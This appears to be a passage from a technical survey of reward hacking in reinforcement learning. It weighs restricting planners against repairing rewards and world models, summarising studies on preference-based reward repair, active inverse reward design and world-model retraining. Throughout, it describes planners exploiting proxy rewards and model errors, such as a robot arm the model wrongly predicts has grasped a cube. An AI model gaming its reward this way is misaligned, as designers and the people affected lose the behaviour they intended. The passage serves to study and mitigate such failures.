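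A penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence works over a wider range of strengths, from about 0.07 to 0.60. But if B had been as rare as C among the couriers' trips, both routes would get the same penalty under either measure, and C would still rank above B at every strength.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that hacked the observed reward. The tests covered four small grid worlds, KL and square-root chi-squared penalties on occupancies, and two ways of turning learned values into policies, for 16 combinations with ten training runs each. In nine combinations, no run had such a strength. In the Absent Supervisor world, such a strength existed in every run with one way of forming the policies, but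 in only 40% to 50% of runs with the other.

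## Whether to restrict the planner or repair the reward and the model

If no penalty strength ranks good behaviour above a hack, tuning the penalty cannot help, and the designer has to change the reward. Advocates of repair think designers should often do so even when a restriction would work. A restriction lowers performance for as long as the faulty reward or world model stays in use, and it can rule out good policies that nobody has thought of yet. Correcting the fault lets the planner search widely again.

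*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that penalizing a planner for leaving a reference policy doesn't work well when the reference policy performs poorly. A strong penalty keeps the new policy poor too, while a weak one lets the planner exploit the proxy. The paper concludes that in tasks without a good reference policy, the reward itself must change.

### Correcting a proxy with comparisons

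The paper's method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the reward that a person wrote and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′),

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
3. Pair each run of one policy with each run of the other, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
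4. Fit g to all the answers so far.

When the proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, g could fix the order by raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's reward, because the training objective penalises any correction to the better run. The objective also penalises corrections to either run when the proxy ranked the pair correctly.

Suppose the delivery robot has a corrected map and its reference policy takes route A. The proxy return is 5 for route A, 7 for route B and 9 for route C, so the planner picks C, but the person prefers A to C. The method lowers C's return below 5, and the robot takes B in the next round. The person prefers B to A, which matches the proxy's ranking, so the repair is finished. If the method had instead raised A's return above 9, the robot would have stayed on A, even though the person prefers B.

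The reference policy serves as a point of comparison here and does not limit the search. The researchers also tested a rival method that compares the current policy's runs only with each other. In the tomato-watering world, the robot trained this way kept heading for the sprinkler. It learned from the comparisons to value the few tomatoes on the way and never explored the rest of the grid.

The paper proves that once a round leaves the policy unchanged, the policy earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. By then, the person has compared every run of the policy with every run of the reference policy. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so no reference run does better under that reward. Since the repaired reward agrees with all the person's answers, no reference run has a higher true return either.

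The proof assumes error-free answers that depend on how far each run's choices fall short of the best ones, but the answers in the experiments were noisy and depended on the total reward. Repair can also stop too early. If the robot's proxy gave a return of 6 to a route truly worth 8, the robot would settle on B and never try that route.

The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic and glucose control, and on a harder version of the tomato world. A program answered the questions using the true reward.

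| Environment | Runs recorded from each policy per round | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, tomatoes | 19 | 361 |
| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 |

Repair produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments. It also outperformed an occupancy penalty on the unrepaired proxy, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the penalty's type and strength. But repair also had extra information, from thousands of answers. After two rounds, it performed much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch.

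Repair worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a good one, although the resulting policy is then guaranteed only to match random behaviour. The proxy had to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato world, repair did not reach near-optimal performance.

### Choosing the question or the test

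Repair from comparisons finds errors that the planner is already exploiting. Two other methods look for the questions or situations that would reveal the most about the designer's intent. Both build on inverse reward design, which infers a range of possible rewards from the one the designer wrote.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of a shopper who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The shopper adjusts a reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. The finished reward shows which flight is best but not how the others compare. The program therefore has the shopper choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With the first it would pick a $6 overnight flight, and with the second an $8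 daytime flight. Choosing the second reveals the shopper's dislike of overnight flights.

The program selects each question by its expected information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known.

So a good question is one whose answer the program can't predict now but could if it knew what the designer wanted. The second term excludes questions the designer would find hard to answer.

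In simulation, asking as few as five randomly chosen small questions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further. The designer can also answer by adjusting a few weights while the program holds the rest fixed. The program could use such answers about simple weighted sums to infer a true reward that included hundreds of interactions between features. But like ordinary inverse reward design, this method cannot learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

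He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, help the designer repair the reward by changing the environment it is tested in. Their program samples candidate environments, estimates how much the designer's response to each would reveal about the intended reward, and presents the most informative one. The designer revises the reward to work there, and the program updates its range of rewards the designer might intend.

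They tested the method on a simplified driving task where a car had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than choosing tests at random or by how close the other cars and obstacles were. One informative test was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the method produced the fewest violations of seven rules about collisions, leaving the road and similar faults. It also found narrow misses that broke none of the rules.

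The program can propose only environments from the set available during development. If that set contains no flower beds, the designer will not see the robot cross one. Estimating the value of each test also requires planning under many possible rewards, which would be slow for a complex machine.

These methods require far fewer questions than repair from comparisons. Mindermann and colleagues used 20 questions per experiment, and He and Dragan's experts revised their rewards over four rounds. But each answer takes more work, and the designer has to supply suitable features, though He and Dragan's method lets the designer add new ones along the way. No published test compares all three methods on the same task.

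### Retraining the world model on the planner's plans

Designers can repair a world model in a similar way, by carrying out the planner's plans and training the model on what really happens. Sommer and Schilling (2026) did this in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* for a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. Their planner is a neural network that learns to improve plans inside a frozen world model, which gives it many chances to exploit the model's errors. In some failures, the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp.

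Each round of repair consisted of recording 3,600 episodes of the planner's behaviour, mixing them in equal parts with the original expert data, and retraining first the model and then the planner. The adjusted score in the table is the share of the possible improvement over doing nothing that the planner achieved. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time because many goals are already nearly met.

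| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The false grasps became much rarer with LeWM. However, Sommer and Schilling report that retraining reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, and that they do not know when it will recur.

Retraining on the planner's own plans does not always help. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied gradient-based planners, which adjust each action in the direction that most improves the model's predicted result. They ran the planners' plans in a simulator, recorded the true outcomes and retrained the world model DINO-WM on them. They also tried adversarial retraining, which makes the small changes to recorded states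 and actions that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome from the changed inputs. The table gives success rates with replanning.

| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's plans | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that a lack of training data did not necessarily cause the failures. Adversarial retraining made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so the planner was less likely to get stuck on a poor plan. The retraining also needs no simulator, but adversarial perturbations that are too large can make the model worse.

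The two studies use different planners, models and tasks, so they do not show exactly when retraining on the planner's plans works. One plausible explanation is that new data can correct a specific error in the model, such as the magical grasp, but helps less when the model's predictions are hard for the planner to search.

### What repair costs and what it misses

Repair often requires someone to watch the failure that a restriction is meant to prevent. In the first round of reward repair, the program runs the policy that exploits the uncorrected proxy, such as the traffic-control policy that blocks the ramp. These runs were harmless because they were simulated. Sommer and Schilling's 3,600 episodes per round were also simulated, but the same failures on a real robot arm could break things.

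A simulator removes the danger only if it shows the harm. If the delivery robot's simulator shows no flowers, a person watching route C has no reason to object. Repairing the reward therefore depends on having a world model that is accurate about whatever people care about. Repairing only the world model can also make things worse, as it did when the robot crossed the flower bed because its map had been corrected.

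Repair also depends on the quality of the feedback. It produced worse policies in the tomato world when the researchers doubled the noise in the simulated person's answers, so that a pair the person had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. Real people may also make the same mistake repeatedly, which would steer the correction in the wrong direction.

Even a successfully repaired reward can be wrong in cases nobody checked. In glucose control, performance fell when the researchers trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, though longer training did no harm in traffic and pandemic control. The paper recommends training for the same length of time as during the repair, which itself limits the search. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies more generally that a repaired reward that is still imperfect remains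 hackable on almost any large set of policies.

### Errors that need no correction

A designer does not have to correct every error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on policy gradient, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the training pressure on an answer is

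probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

An answer with a below-average reward loses probability, so it rarely matters whether a bad answer scores −0.5 or −1. An error on a very unlikely answer also has little effect at first, because training changes an answer's probability in proportion to that probability. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign.

Some errors in a proxy reward even speed up training. Suppose a policy gives the best answer, worth 1, with a probability of 0.1% and a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, with a probability of 10%, and all other answers are worth −1. The average reward is about −0.82, and training pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer 89 times as strongly as towards the best one. Training on the true reward can therefore stall on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer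 −1 avoids this, so correcting that error would slow training.

The harmful reward errors are those that overrate bad answers. Giving a bad answer a very high score can cause reward hacking, and even a middling score can make training stall. This supports Preference-Based Reward Repair's choice to lower the reward for overrated behaviour and leave the rest of the proxy unchanged.

However, whether a reward error counts as benign depends on the planner. The proof that errors on unlikely answers are benign requires the initial probability of those answers to be exponentially small in the length of training. A planner that searches for the highest score, such as best-of-n with thousands of samples, may find those answers. The theory also assumes a simple policy and exact gradients.

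Designers can't yet identify the harmful errors reliably. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and tested whether accuracy measures that ignore harmless errors predicted which reward model worked best. These measures usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

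### When to restrict and when to repair

Suppose the delivery robot may take only route A, where its return is 2 lower per trip than on route B. To repair the reward, someone must watch the robot cross the flower bed once, which gives a return 15 lower than a trip on A, and then give feedback, which subtracts another 5. The repair makes up for this loss of 20 after 10 trips. If the crossing had a true return of −10,000, making up the loss would take 5,005 trips, and few designers would allow the trial.

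Restriction is therefore the better choice when a single mistake would do great harm and no trustworthy simulator can show it. Repair is better when failures can be observed with little harm or effort, people can judge them easily and the machine will do the same task many times. When expert feedback is expensive, restriction is better unless a few well-chosen questions are enough to make the repair.

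Frequent changes to the task can favour either restriction or repair. If the estate's layout changes every week, a corrected map soon goes out of date, and a limit on uncertain predictions may be more useful. But a corrected reward for flowers still applies on a new estate, whereas a reference policy recorded on the old one may be useless there.

A designer can also combine the two approaches. Sommer and Schilling retrain the world model and keep every planned action within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated average. A designer can also restrict the real machine to trusted behaviour while a planner searches freely in a simulator, where people can judge its failures safely. Run-time checks on plans can catch some errors that the repair missed.

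Restricting the planner during repair can be counterproductive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested a version of repair that also penalised the policy for departing from the reference policy's occupancy. Even with the same training objective for the correction, this version needed more comparisons than unrestricted repair in every environment except traffic. A likely reason is that the penalty kept the planner away from the behaviour that people needed to see and correct.

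After a repair, the designer can loosen the restriction, but it is hard to know by how much. In Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, raising the correlation between the proxy and the true reward from 0.8 to 0.98 cuts the required penalty weight from 0.6σ to 0.2σ. But that correlation is measured only over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A repair that corrects errors elsewhere makes the reward safer to optimise without changing the measured correlation.
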